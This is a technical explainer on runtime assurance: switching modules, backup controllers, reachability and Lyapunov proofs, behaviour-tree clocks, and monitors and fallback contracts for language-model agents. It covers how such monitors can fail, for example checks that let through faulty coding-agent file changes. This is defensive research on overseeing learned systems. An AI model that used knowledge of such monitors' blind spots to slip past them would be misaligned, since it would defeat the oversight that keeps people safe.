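Control can switch back and forth between the backup and the learned policy. Suppose the return set is as large as the conditions allow, so that it contains every state from which the vehicle is safe for 0.2 seconds under any commands. At one check, the vehicle is 3.7 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, and the backup brakes at once. After 0.1 seconds, the vehicle has slowed to 3.6 m/s and is 3.32 metres from the wall. The switching distance at this speed is only 3.22 metres, so the module returns control to the learned policy, which speeds the vehicle up to 4 m/s again. At the next check, the vehicle is 2.94 metres from the wall, and the backup has to take over again.

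Rapid switching between the learned policy and its fallback is called oscillation or chattering. It doesn't violate the safety theorem, since the vehicle never leaves the recoverable set, but the ride is jerky and the learned policy makes no useful progress. Two controllers that are each stable on their own can also become unstable when they alternate quickly.

SOTER's conditions guarantee the learned policy only one period of control after each return. A smaller return set can guarantee it more time. If the module returns control only when the vehicle is safe for n periods under any commands, the learned policy keeps control for at least n − 1 periods. With n = 6, the vehicle in the example has to brake to a standstill, 1.7 metres from the wall, before the module returns control. The policy then keeps control for at least half a second, even if it drives straight at the wall.

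With n = 7, a stationary vehicle must be at least 1.96 metres from the wall before the learned policy can regain control. Braking has left it at 1.7 metres, where it will stay, so the policy never gets control back. A well-formed module therefore needs a backup that can reach the return set. A backup that only brakes can't guarantee this, since it may stop the vehicle right against the wall, but one that can also reverse may be able to.

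Desai and colleagues let the programmer choose Δ and the return set. In their drone experiments, they used the largest return set the conditions permit, which lets the faster controller run as much as possible but leaves no gap to prevent oscillation between controllers.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, set a wide gap between the thresholds for switching to the backup and returning control on a real machine, a rod that a small neural network balances on the end of a rotating arm. Their switching module combines the angles and speeds of the rod and arm into one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup takes over when the number reaches 1, and the network regains control only when the number falls below 0.1, a threshold they chose by trial. Because the number grows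 with the square of the distance from balance, the region where the network regains control extends about a third as far in every direction as the recoverable set. With four measured quantities, that region has 1 per cent of the recoverable set's volume. In one test, someone pushed the rod hard, the backup steadied it, and the network resumed balancing.

Another remedy is a minimum time between switches. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) uses one for a quadcopter whose controller changes its settings during flight. The controller must keep each setting it selects for a fixed number of steps, which is harmless because every available setting is safe. In a Simplex architecture, a minimum time is safe for the backup but not for the learned policy, which the module may need to interrupt at any moment.

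SOTER's battery module switches to its backup and back at such different charge levels that it can hardly oscillate between the two. The module belongs to a surveillance drone, and its backup is a planner that lands the drone from wherever it is. Desai and colleagues calculate in advance the most charge a landing could need, from the greatest height the drone reaches, and the most charge any commands could use in 2Δ seconds. The backup takes over when subtracting the second amount from the current charge leaves less than the first. If a landing takes up to 10 per cent of the battery and the drone can use at most 1 per cent in 2Δ seconds, the backup takes over below 11 per cent. Control returns only above 85 per cent, so someone has to recharge the drone first.

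Δ can differ between modules. Charge changes much more slowly than position, so Desai and colleagues let the battery module check less often than the collision-avoidance module. They define the battery's safe states as any charge above zero. This isn't strictly a recoverable set, because no planner can land a high-flying drone on its last 1 per cent, but in practice the switching rule makes up for this by keeping a reserve for landing.

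### The drone experiments and the late backups

The surveillance drone had to fly between points in a city. Desai and colleagues kept the conditions simple, with no wind and only fixed obstacles known in advance. The untrusted flight controller came with the drone's autopilot software. It raised the same problem as a learned controller because it flew for speed, overshot its turns and sometimes hit obstacles. In a separate test, a controller trained on data flew figures of eight, mostly well but sometimes straying dangerously far from the course.

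They measured the average time the drone took to fly from the first of four points to the last:

| Controller | Average time | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller alone | 10 s | Can collide |
| Both, under SOTER's switching rule | 14 s | Covered by the proof |
| Backup alone | 24 s | Covered by the proof |

The switching rule saves 10 of the 14 seconds that flying entirely on the backup would add to the fastest time. The saving depends on how close the route comes to obstacles, so it wouldn't be the same on a narrower street.

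In a much longer simulated test, the drone flew for 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres between random points, with separate SOTER modules protecting its route planner, flight controller and battery. Backups took over and averted a likely failure 109 times, roughly once an hour, but the drone still crashed 34 times. The untrusted controllers were in control for over 96 per cent of the time.

Although the system had a safety proof, the drone crashed about once every three hours. Desai and colleagues found that in all 34 crashes the switching module had switched correctly, but the computer hadn't run the backup in time for the drone to recover. The share of switches that failed was 31 per cent if the 109 takeovers include these crashes, and 24 per cent if they don't. They don't give a crash count for the same flights without backups, so we can't tell from the test how much the backups improved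 safety overall.

The theorem assumes that the backup runs at least once every Δ seconds, so the crashes don't contradict it. The simulated drone's software relied on the timers of an ordinary operating system, which may run a program late when the computer is busy. In the wall example, an extra delay of 0.1 seconds can cause a crash. In the worst case the proof allows, the backup starts braking 2.89 metres from the wall and needs 2.88 metres to stop. If it starts 0.1 seconds later than that, it is 2.39 metres from the wall and needs 3.38.

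Desai and colleagues expected that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. Nesti and colleagues used one for their balancing rod. They divided one computer into two isolated parts, with the neural network running under Linux on three processor cores and the backup and switching module running under the real-time system on a fourth. The switching module checks the rod every 2 milliseconds. It also checks whether the network has delivered a new command and switches to the backup if the network is late, so delays in the untrusted part don't undermine the safety argument.

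Across 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The rod needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, so even a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons nearly missed the deadline at its slowest. With a larger network, the backup would often take over unless the hardware were faster.

Nesti and colleagues left out the look-ahead, though they acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state at least one step ahead, since a single bad command could carry the rod past the point of recovery between checks. They skipped it because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and the problem never arose in their tests. That is reasonable for a laboratory rod, but the experiment demonstrates the switching without guaranteeing that the rod always stays recoverable.

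### Recent tests on robots, drones and satellites

Since 2025, several teams have tested learned policies under runtime assurance on real machines. The tests on ground robots provide the clearest evidence about switching, because the experimenters could deliberately cause problems.

Nesti and colleagues also tested a rover that a neural network drove along a 20-metre corridor. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the backup limits its speed first to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. After a stop, a person has to approve the return of control, which prevents oscillation but leaves the rover waiting. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command followed within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved and triggered the speed limits several times,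 but it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

The rover's safety argument depends partly on the network it is meant to guard against. Nesti and colleagues tested the stopping distance straight ahead at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s. They used shorter distances to the sides because the corridor was only about two metres wide and longer ones would have caused many needless stops. They justify the shorter distances by noting that the network can't request more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack removes that limit, so the sideways margins don't guarantee safety under attack, though the successful run is encouraging.

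*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot that delivers parcels on pavements and must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its learned policy is a network trained to imitate recorded driving (behavioural cloning). The switching module predicts where the policy's next command would take the robot, and allows the command if at least one of two backups could recover from there. This is less cautious than SOTER's rule, which considers every possible command. Control returns to the policy when the robot is well inside a region around the path where the backup is provably stable.

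Jäger and colleagues first ran the system in a simulation that used the same equations as their proof, where predicting one step ahead was enough. They then used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the module must predict when the robot doesn't follow the equations exactly, and tests on the real robot gave a similar figure. They report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults and protected the robot from errors by the learned policy. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. Even a fairly elaborate recoverable set therefore doesn't require the slow checking that uses up so much distance in the wall example.

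*Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes two flights by a real quadrotor drone, one among 10 moving obstacles and the other among 12. The drone's safety filter simulates several fallback manoeuvres 1.5 seconds into the future. The obstacles existed only in software, so the flights tested the filter's predictions about the drone but not its ability to detect obstacles.

The first learned controller to turn a satellite in orbit flew on the 4.2-kilogram InnoCube on 30 October 2025. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained it entirely in simulation. A separate program called the Safety Cage shuts the controller down if the satellite rotates faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis or breaks other limits. The backup applies no control and lets the satellite drift, which is safe because solar panels on every long side collect enough power even while it tumbles. The learned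 controller never regains control automatically, so operators on the ground have to reset the system.

InnoCube's control loop runs once a second, ten times slower than the rover's, but the satellite also moves slowly. Its published torque limit and mass distribution imply that its rotation can speed up by at most about 3.5 degrees per second between checks, even about the axis on which it turns most easily. To be sure of staying below 20 degrees per second with two periods of look-ahead, the system would have to switch at about 13. The Safety Cage reacts at 20 instead, so any extra margin has to lie between 20 and the speed at which damage begins. Djebko and colleagues added some margin in training by penalising the controller for exceeding 10 degrees per second.

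In two later series of seven and six turns, the learned controller settled within 1 degree of its target every time. The satellite's standard controller did so in three and two turns respectively, but nobody had tuned it for such accuracy. These results are informative about the learned controller but provide little evidence about the Safety Cage, because the learned controller completes a turn only if the Safety Cage doesn't intervene.

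The same limitation applies to a larger satellite experiment by Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. A learned policy had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the satellite's control hardware. In orbit, the policy kept the sensor away from the Sun throughout. The team left a full analysis of the runtime assurance system to future work, so the published results don't yet show how well a takeover works.

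The team also fitted a statistical monitor to simulation results and tested it on data from the flight. The monitor uses the activity inside the policy's network to predict whether the policy will meet both requirements. Its prediction began to fall about 900 seconds into the test. At about 1,250 seconds, the Sun had come so close to the target direction that the policy turned the sensor more than 30 degrees away from the target. If the monitor had been running on board, it could have given nearly six minutes' warning. The policy never broke the safety condition, so a switching module that checked only the distance from the Sun would not have intervened, even though the sensor was no longer pointing at the target.

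## What the backup controller must guarantee

A backup controller can meet every condition in SOTER's rule without finishing the subtask, because the return set can be far from the next door. A subtask contract also requires the robot to reach the exit set, because the next policy can't start until the robot is there.

### When a backup restores the contract

The original contract still holds after a handover if the backup meets these conditions:

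- Every state in which the module may switch lies in the backup's recoverable set. That set now contains only states from which the backup can finish the subtask safely, so being able to brake in time is not enough.
- The backup ends in the same exit set as the learned policy.
- It gets there in the time left, with a high enough probability.

The recoverable set shrinks during the run as time runs out. Suppose the second room has a time limit of 60 seconds, and a slow backup that follows the wall needs up to 40 seconds to reach the next door. A handover after 20 seconds leaves enough time from anywhere in the room. After 50 seconds, the backup can finish in time only from places within 10 seconds of the door. From anywhere else, it is as safe as before but reaches the door too late.

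The required probability depends on how often the module switches. The detector from earlier catches all 16 failures in 1,000 runs and raises 49 false alarms, so the backup takes over in 65 runs, and the other 935 succeed. Since the contract allows 16 failures, the backup has to finish 49 of its 65 runs, or about 75 per cent. If the detector misses 6 of the 16 failures, the backup gets 59 runs and may fail in only 10 of them, so it has to finish 83 per cent. In both cases, the backup must succeed at least as often as the learned policy would have in the same runs.

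Those figures apply to the room as it was during testing. If somebody later polishes the floor, every run might end in a handover. The backup then needs to succeed with probability at least 0.984 from every state in which the module may switch. That is enough no matter how often the module switches, provided the monitor misses no failures.

A backup is a substitute for the learned policy. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) defines when one implementation of a subtask may replace another. As in the contracts used so far, the replacement must succeed within the time limit, with the required probability, from the worst entry state. It must also leave the team's probability of choosing each possible next subtask unchanged.

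For example, suppose the second room leads to either of two third rooms. The robot can cross one with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.96. If it normally chooses the easier room nine times in ten, its overall chance of crossing the third room is 0.987, above the 0.984 it needs. A backup that always sends it to the harder room lowers that chance to 0.96, even if the backup never fails at its own subtask.

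Klukas and Neary don't require the backup to reach the same exit states as often as the learned controller does. In theory this makes no difference, because each contract holds from the worst entry state. But their success rates are estimates from trial runs, which they acknowledge are not certified worst-case bounds.

A backup can therefore regularly finish in a state that the learned policy rarely reaches and from which the next policy performs badly. Suppose the third policy succeeds 99 per cent of the time from the middle of the doorway but only 80 per cent from its left edge. If the second policy finishes at the left edge once in 50 runs, engineers will measure a success rate of about 98.6 per cent for the third. The backup that follows the left wall finishes at the left edge every time. It reaches the correct exit set, but the third policy then succeeds only 80 per cent of the time.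 To avoid this, engineers have to test the third policy from the backup's finishing positions, or have the backup move to the middle of the doorway first.

Replacing a policy halfway through a subtask is different from replacing it before the subtask starts. Klukas and Neary demonstrate their method in a maze where chess pieces press plates to open gates, and during training their algorithm reassigns some plates to pieces that are better at reaching them. A backup may instead have to take over at full speed beside the lava, where a controller that meets the whole contract from the doorway may be useless.

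### Backups that preserve less

Many backups can't restore the contract, but they can still preserve part of it:

| What the backup does | Example in the second room | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the subtask | Follows the wall to the next door | Safety and the exit set, perhaps with a later deadline or a lower probability |
| Returns to a known state | Backs out to the first doorway | Safety, and a chance to try again if time allows |
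| Only stays safe | Waits well clear of the lava | Safety |
| Stops and calls a person | Cuts the motors and sends an alert | Safety for as long as stopping is safe; the rest depends on the person |

Returning to a known state is most useful when failures happen by chance. If the learned policy fails 16 times in 1,000 and a second attempt is independent of the first, both fail only about once in 4,000 runs. If the policy failed because the lamp is out, the second attempt will probably fail too.

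Stopping isn't safe for every machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, suggest that a car could pull over and a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. Fast fixed-wing aircraft have to keep moving, so they could fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes.

According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work on runtime assurance mostly protects the vehicle, for example from collisions or from leaving the road. The framework also checks whether each high-level command leaves the mission achievable, meaning that the vehicle can still pass its checkpoints and avoid restricted areas within its remaining budget. A backup that parks safely would pass the older kind of check but could still make the mission unachievable.

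### Proving a backup before deployment

The most direct proof uses the backup's reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in at each moment after a switch. Engineers compute this set from all the states in which the module may switch. If the set never touches the lava and lies wholly inside the exit set by the deadline, the backup always finishes the subtask, provided the model of the robot is accurate.

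Engineers can also work backwards from the danger. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain the standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It assigns each state x a value:

> V(x) = the smallest distance to danger that the machine will ever reach from x, under the best possible control

For the vehicle approaching a wall, the best possible control is to brake at once. If it starts d metres from the wall at speed v and its maximum deceleration is a, the value is its distance from the wall when it stops, d − v²/(2a). At 3.76 metres and 4 m/s, with a = 4 m/s², the value is 1.76 metres. A negative value means that a crash is unavoidable. The states with a value of zero or more form the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some backup could keep the vehicle safe. A particular backup may do worse than the best control.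 For example, one that brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s, so it would hit a wall 3.76 metres away.

The wall example has a simple formula because only distance and speed matter. For most machines, a computer must calculate the value at every point of a grid. With 50 points per variable, the wall example would need 2,500 grid points. Wang and colleagues' example of a car on a race track has five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate) and would need over 300 million. A fighter aircraft described by 16 variables would need about 10²⁷. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables, and even small problems take seconds to minutes.

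Neural networks can approximate the value without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. The method can also find the states from which a machine can reach a target while avoiding danger, which a backup needs in order to finish a subtask. But an approximation doesn't prove that a state is safe. If the network overestimates the value near the edge of the safe set, the module may let the learned policy enter a state from which no backup can recover.

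Another approach uses a Lyapunov function, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls while the backup is in control. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the backup brings the system to the target. If the function falls everywhere inside one of its contour lines, except at the target, the system can't cross that line outwards, so every state inside it is in the region of attraction.

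For example, a backup might steer the robot towards the centre line of a doorway. The robot's offset from that line is x metres and changes at a rate of −x + x³ metres per second. The Lyapunov function V = x² then changes at a rate of −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative when the robot is off the line by less than 1 metre. The region of attraction therefore extends 1 metre to either side, and beyond that the backup steers the robot further from the line.

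The same function also gives the time limit that the contract requires. If the robot starts within 0.8 metres of the line and the exit set extends 0.2 metres to each side, V has to fall from at most 0.64 to 0.04. It falls by at least 0.077 per second over that range, so this takes at most 7.8 seconds. The exact solution is 1.9 seconds, so a designer who relied on the bound would switch about six seconds earlier than necessary.

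*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports that the regions of attraction engineers derive by hand are similarly conservative, and that a Lyapunov function that is partly a neural network gives less conservative estimates. A trained function needs a separate proof that it decreases everywhere it should. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami provide one in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026). They divide the possible states into boxes, and a program bounds the function's rate of change in each box and subdivides any box where the bound is inconclusive. They tested this on six simulated systems, including a robot arm and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Halving a box along every axis produces 64 smaller boxes in six dimensions and 65,536 in 16, so the work grows quickly with the number of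 state variables.

Mehmood and colleagues point out that engineers can calculate a backup controller and its switching rule directly if the machine's equations and safety limits are linear. No such general method exists for nonlinear machines.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup's plan instead

Mehmood and colleagues avoid proving the backup beforehand. In their Black-Box Simplex Architecture, the module checks each plan that the backup produces, and always keeps one checked plan in reserve. At every step:

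1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. The backup adds the commands it would give afterwards, producing a complete sequence.
3. The module simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the machine stays safe throughout and would remain safe for ever if it kept repeating the last command.
4. If the module accepts the sequence, it replaces the stored one. If the sequence fails the check or arrives late, the module keeps the stored one.
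5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module removes that command from the store. When only one command is left, it stays there and repeats.

The safety proof is by induction. If the stored sequence is safe from the current state, then after the machine carries out the sequence's first command, the remainder is safe from the new state. The module can replace the remainder only with another safe sequence. The machine therefore stays safe whatever either controller proposes, as long as the first stored sequence is safe.

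Safety instead depends on the module never accepting an unsafe sequence, its model of the machine being accurate, and a safe sequence existing before the machine starts. For a parked robot, that sequence can be to stay parked. A module that rejected everything would satisfy the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned policy keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: every command it gives is recoverable, the backup finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

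Checking one specific plan can be much less cautious than considering every possible command. In the wall example with checks every 0.1 seconds, SOTER's rule takes control 3.76 metres from the wall. Under Black-Box Simplex, the learned policy could still accelerate for one step at 2.85 metres, because the braking commands would already be stored, and the vehicle would stop one centimetre from the wall. That margin assumes a perfect model and no delay, so a real module would need to allow for errors.

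#### Tests with robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in two simulations. In the first, robots start at rest around a circle and cross to the opposite side without coming closer than 1.7 units to each other. Both controllers plan by solving an optimisation problem, and the team deliberately made them unreliable by stopping the solver early.

With seven robots, the backup's plan at step 11 had two paths that crossed. The module rejected it, and the stored plan brought all the robots to safety. With 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals and returned control to the main controller afterwards. All 12 reached their targets, and the smallest separation was 1.724.

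The team also timed the check for seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, and then with small random disturbances. The robots have 28 variables in total, far too many to handle with a grid, yet computing the reachable set took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The computation is fast because the module needs to follow only one plan from roughly one starting state and the robots' equations of motion are linear.

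In the second simulation, F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The main controller simply sends each aircraft to the far side. The backup consists of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft, so in this case the learned component is the backup. These are the closest distances between any two aircraft:

| Aircraft | Collision-avoidance networks alone | Black-Box Simplex | Required distance |
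|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft | 1,500 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft | 1,500 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft | 1,500 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced long detours, while Black-Box Simplex allowed nearly direct routes. With seven, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 277 feet. Black-Box Simplex prevented collisions at required distances of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 feet without retraining the networks.

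The F-16 check simulates a single future with no wind or sensor error, so a margin of half a foot is little evidence that real aircraft would be safe. The check may also be too slow. The laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second control step. A late check is safe because the aircraft follow the stored plan, but the main controller loses control until a check finishes in time.

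These results date from 2021. The quadrotor flights described earlier used a related method on a real drone in 2026.

#### Storing a plan that finishes the subtask

Mehmood and colleagues check only the safety condition, but the induction also works for the rest of the contract. The module could reject any sequence that doesn't end in the exit set before the deadline. If a stored sequence finishes in time, the rest of it still does after the robot carries out the first command. The learned policy could then take risks because the module would always have a complete route to the next door in reserve.

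A fixed sequence of commands doesn't correct errors. If the speed estimate is off by 0.1 m/s, the predicted position is off by 0.1 metres after one second of braking but by 6 metres after a 60-second crossing. The backup would have to adjust its commands along the way, and the module would have to include those adjustments in its check.

### Fallbacks for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, such as calls to software tools or commands to devices. Some agents have a verified backup. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, learned agents do the work and a rules engine can switch to a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm. But no simple, proven controller exists to take over a half-finished refund or an arbitrary household chore. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in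 AI Agents* (2026), how to adapt ideas such as Simplex to these agents is an open question.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract" for high-risk agents. Unlike a subtask contract, it specifies when an agent may act and doesn't promise that the agent will succeed. An action goes ahead only if it passes every mandatory check, whatever its overall score, and an unknown result counts as a failure. After a failure, the agent may retry a limited number of times, switch to another component, escalate to a person, defer the action or stop.

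Suppose an agent preparing a medication order finds that the patient's medication list is out of date. It first refreshes the list, then asks a qualified clinician to approve the order. If no clinician can respond in time, the agent must defer or stop, because a missing review never counts as approval. The contract names someone responsible for the safe fallback, but somebody still has to make sure that waiting is safe. Zabolotnii acknowledges that delayed care can itself cause harm.

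Zabolotnii tested the checks on file changes made by coding agents. In the original test set, the checks blocked all 63 changes that they should have blocked. When a language model from another company wrote a new test set without seeing the checks, they let through 35 of 79 faulty changes. Some of these were test errors or outside the checks' intended scope, but 16 of the remaining 62 were real misses. A strict rule for combining checks doesn't help when no check detects the fault.

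Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, give agents that control devices more ways to recover. Their system has no backup controller either. Each device capability has a contract that states when the agent may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence would confirm that effect, and what to do if something goes wrong. Suppose the agent has to put an object in a cabinet and close the door:

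- If a sensor confirms that the command to open the cabinet failed, the agent may retry if the contract allows it.
- If the cabinet opened but has since closed, the agent may open it again. This repairs the state and doesn't use up a retry.
- If the agent has sent the command to place the object but can't tell whether it worked, it may look again or stop. It may not repeat the command.

The last rule follows from a limit that Li and colleagues prove. Suppose a laboratory device receives a command to dispense a chemical, and its reply is lost. Repeating the command doubles the dose if the chemical is already in the flask, but never repeating it leaves the task unfinished if it isn't. Without information that distinguishes these cases, an agent can't guarantee all three of the properties we want, which are that it eventually finishes, never dispenses twice and never falsely reports success.

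They also prove that the system never wrongly reports completion and never repeats an action without permission under its rules. Both proofs assume correct contracts, reliable evidence and full control over every command to a device. In the main simulated test, they ran each method once in 17 situations, 14 where the agent was supposed to finish and three where it was supposed to stop. ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls are published methods that they reimplemented:

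| Method | Finished with valid evidence | Commands sent against the rules | Stopped safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF-EA | 14 of 14 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| ToolGate | 9 of 14 | 10 | 2 of 3 |
| Verified Tool Calls | 12 of 14 | 14 | 0 of 3 |
| No checks | 11 of 14 | 14 | 0 of 3 |

Li and colleagues then had a language model do simulated household chores. In three runs, the container closed after the agent opened it, and each time the agent reopened it and finished. In another three, the agent placed the object but received no evidence that it had done so. ADF-EA blocked four attempts to repeat the action, and in all three runs the agent stopped with the container still open.

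In another test with five agent frameworks, the agents finished all 50 tasks they were allowed to finish, both with and without ADF-EA. Without it, they also made 50 calls to unavailable devices. These tests show that the rules work in situations designed to exercise them, but not how often real devices would cause such situations or how reliable the evidence would be.

A plan made in advance can give an agent a way to finish after the monitor blocks an action. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plan with branches for different outcomes before it uses any tools. A proof checker then tests whether the plan follows the rules, uses each tool correctly and can never get stuck. For a flight cancellation, it would reject a plan that didn't first check whether the passenger had already flown. During the task, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule,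 and the agent looks for another route in the plan.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four language models and recorded no rule violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88 per cent of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 per cent for the best alternative. On retail tasks, the figures were 90 and 46 per cent. On longer tasks with files and documents, they were 19 and 12 per cent, so most remained unfinished even with SOTERIA.

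The absence of violations depends on the rules being right, and He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The plan is also weaker than a verified backup controller, because the same language model has to carry it out. If the plan contains no other route, the model has to improvise. The monitor can then stop it from breaking a rule but can't make it finish the task.

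## Switching when the learned policy stops making progress

A switching module that checks only for danger won't react to a robot that circles a chair far from the lava. It leaves the learned policy in control until the time limit has passed. The module also has to check the progress condition to catch this kind of breach.

### Why a progress condition needs a deadline

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A recording of a run can prove that the robot broke a safety property, for example by showing a wheel in the lava. It cannot prove that the robot broke a liveness property, such as eventually reaching the door, because a robot that has circled for an hour could still leave the circle in the next minute.

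The exception, in theory, is that a robot will circle forever if it returns to exactly the same state, nothing in the room changes, and its policy always chooses the same action in a given state. But real robots hardly ever return to exactly the same state, and many learned policies choose actions partly at random.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that Simplex can handle a liveness property that has a deadline, such as a rover having to visit all its targets within a set time. The switching module checks one update period ahead for a violation, and a liveness property with no deadline is never violated in any particular period.

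A subtask contract already contains a deadline, as in "The robot reaches the door within 60 seconds." The module has to switch before that deadline, while the backup still has enough time to finish, just as it has to switch to braking while a vehicle's distance from the wall is still greater than its braking distance.

### A time limit for the learned policy

Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, use a clock. They build it into a behaviour tree, a way of arranging controllers by priority that began in computer games and spread to robotics. A program runs through the tree at regular intervals. Each part reports success, failure or "still running", and these reports determine which controller acts. In this case the tree amounts to three rules, which the program checks in order:

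1. If the robot is too close to danger, the emergency controller acts.
2. Otherwise, if the time limit has passed, the backup acts.
3. Otherwise, the learned policy acts.

The emergency controller only has to get the robot away from danger. The backup has to reach the goal from wherever the robot is when the time limit passes, and it needs a proven upper bound on how long that takes. Sprague and Ögren prove that, under conditions discussed below, the whole arrangement is safe and finishes in bounded time:

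> time to finish ≤ time limit for the learned policy + longest time the backup needs

The second term includes any time the emergency controller needs to bring the robot to a state from which the backup can finish.

In the second room, the wall-following backup needs up to 40 of the 60 seconds, so the learned policy can run for at most 20. If the emergency controller might need 5 seconds before the backup starts, the learned policy can run for at most 15.

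The argument holds for any learned policy, including one that stands still, because the policy never acts again after the time limit. Its earlier actions matter only through the state they leave the robot in. However, the clock has to keep running while the emergency controller acts. If the clock restarted after every intervention and the policy drove towards the lava every ten seconds, the emergency controller would push the robot back each time, the clock would never reach 20 seconds, and the backup would never take over.

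### How the emergency controller and the backup can block each other

Suppose the backup's route to the door passes 0.5 metres from the lava, and the emergency controller takes over whenever the robot comes within 0.6 metres of it. The emergency controller backs the robot away and returns control to the backup, which takes the same route again. This cycle repeats, so the robot never reaches the door even though both controllers work as designed.

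The first of two theorems by Sprague and Ögren rules this out if two conditions hold. The backup's region of attraction, together with the goal, must be exactly the set of states in which the emergency controller stays inactive, and the robot must never leave that region on its way to the goal. If the inactive set were smaller than this region, the backup's route could cross the set's edge and trigger the emergency controller. If it were larger, the robot could be out of danger but in a place from which the backup never finishes, such as an alcove whose walls it follows endlessly.

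Sprague and Ögren acknowledge that an exact match is hard to achieve and verify. Their second theorem replaces it with a gap between two thresholds, much like the gap that prevents oscillation between a learned policy and its backup. The emergency controller takes over when the robot leaves a large outer region and keeps control until the robot is inside a smaller inner one. The backup's region of attraction, together with the goal, must contain the inner region and lie within the outer one. In the second room, the emergency controller could take over at 0.4 metres from the lava and move the robot back to 1.5 metres, provided the backup, starting from 1.5 metres or more, always finishes without coming closer than 0.4.

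The remaining states are those inside the outer region from which the backup may not finish. From these, the theorem requires the backup to leave the outer region in finite time, a condition that circling in the alcove would violate. Leaving triggers the emergency controller, which then moves the robot to a place where the backup can finish.

Later work extended the idea to larger trees. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) numbers the controllers and proves that the task finishes if no controller keeps control indefinitely and control passes only to a higher-numbered controller or to success. The circular hand-offs beside the lava break the rule about numbering. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) also relies on regions of attraction and guarantees nothing outside them.

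*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) applies similar conditions to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Each controller must leave its operating region, the states in which the tree selects it, within a fixed number of steps. While doing so, it must also stay inside a larger set of states, which prevents it from undoing what earlier controllers achieved. A learned policy that met both conditions would not need a timer, but engineers would have to show that it met them.

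### The pendulum experiment

Sprague and Ögren tested their tree on a simulated cart with a pole that starts out hanging down. The controller has to swing the pole up and balance it by moving the cart. They trained a small neural network on 354,918 examples taken from optimal swing-ups, and used a hand-designed controller with a published stability proof as the backup. Impulse is the total force applied to the cart over time, so it measures effort:

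| Controller | Time to finish | Impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 10.249 s | 3.696 N·s |
| Neural network alone | 10.253 s | 3.734 N·s |
| Backup alone | 20.161 s | 8.402 N·s |
| Behaviour tree with both | 14.785 s | 4.479 N·s |

The combination takes 4.5 seconds longer than the network, but it takes 5.4 seconds less than the backup and uses 47 per cent less impulse. The network finishes almost optimally by itself, so these figures measure how much the clock worsens performance. Its benefit would appear only with a network that stalls.

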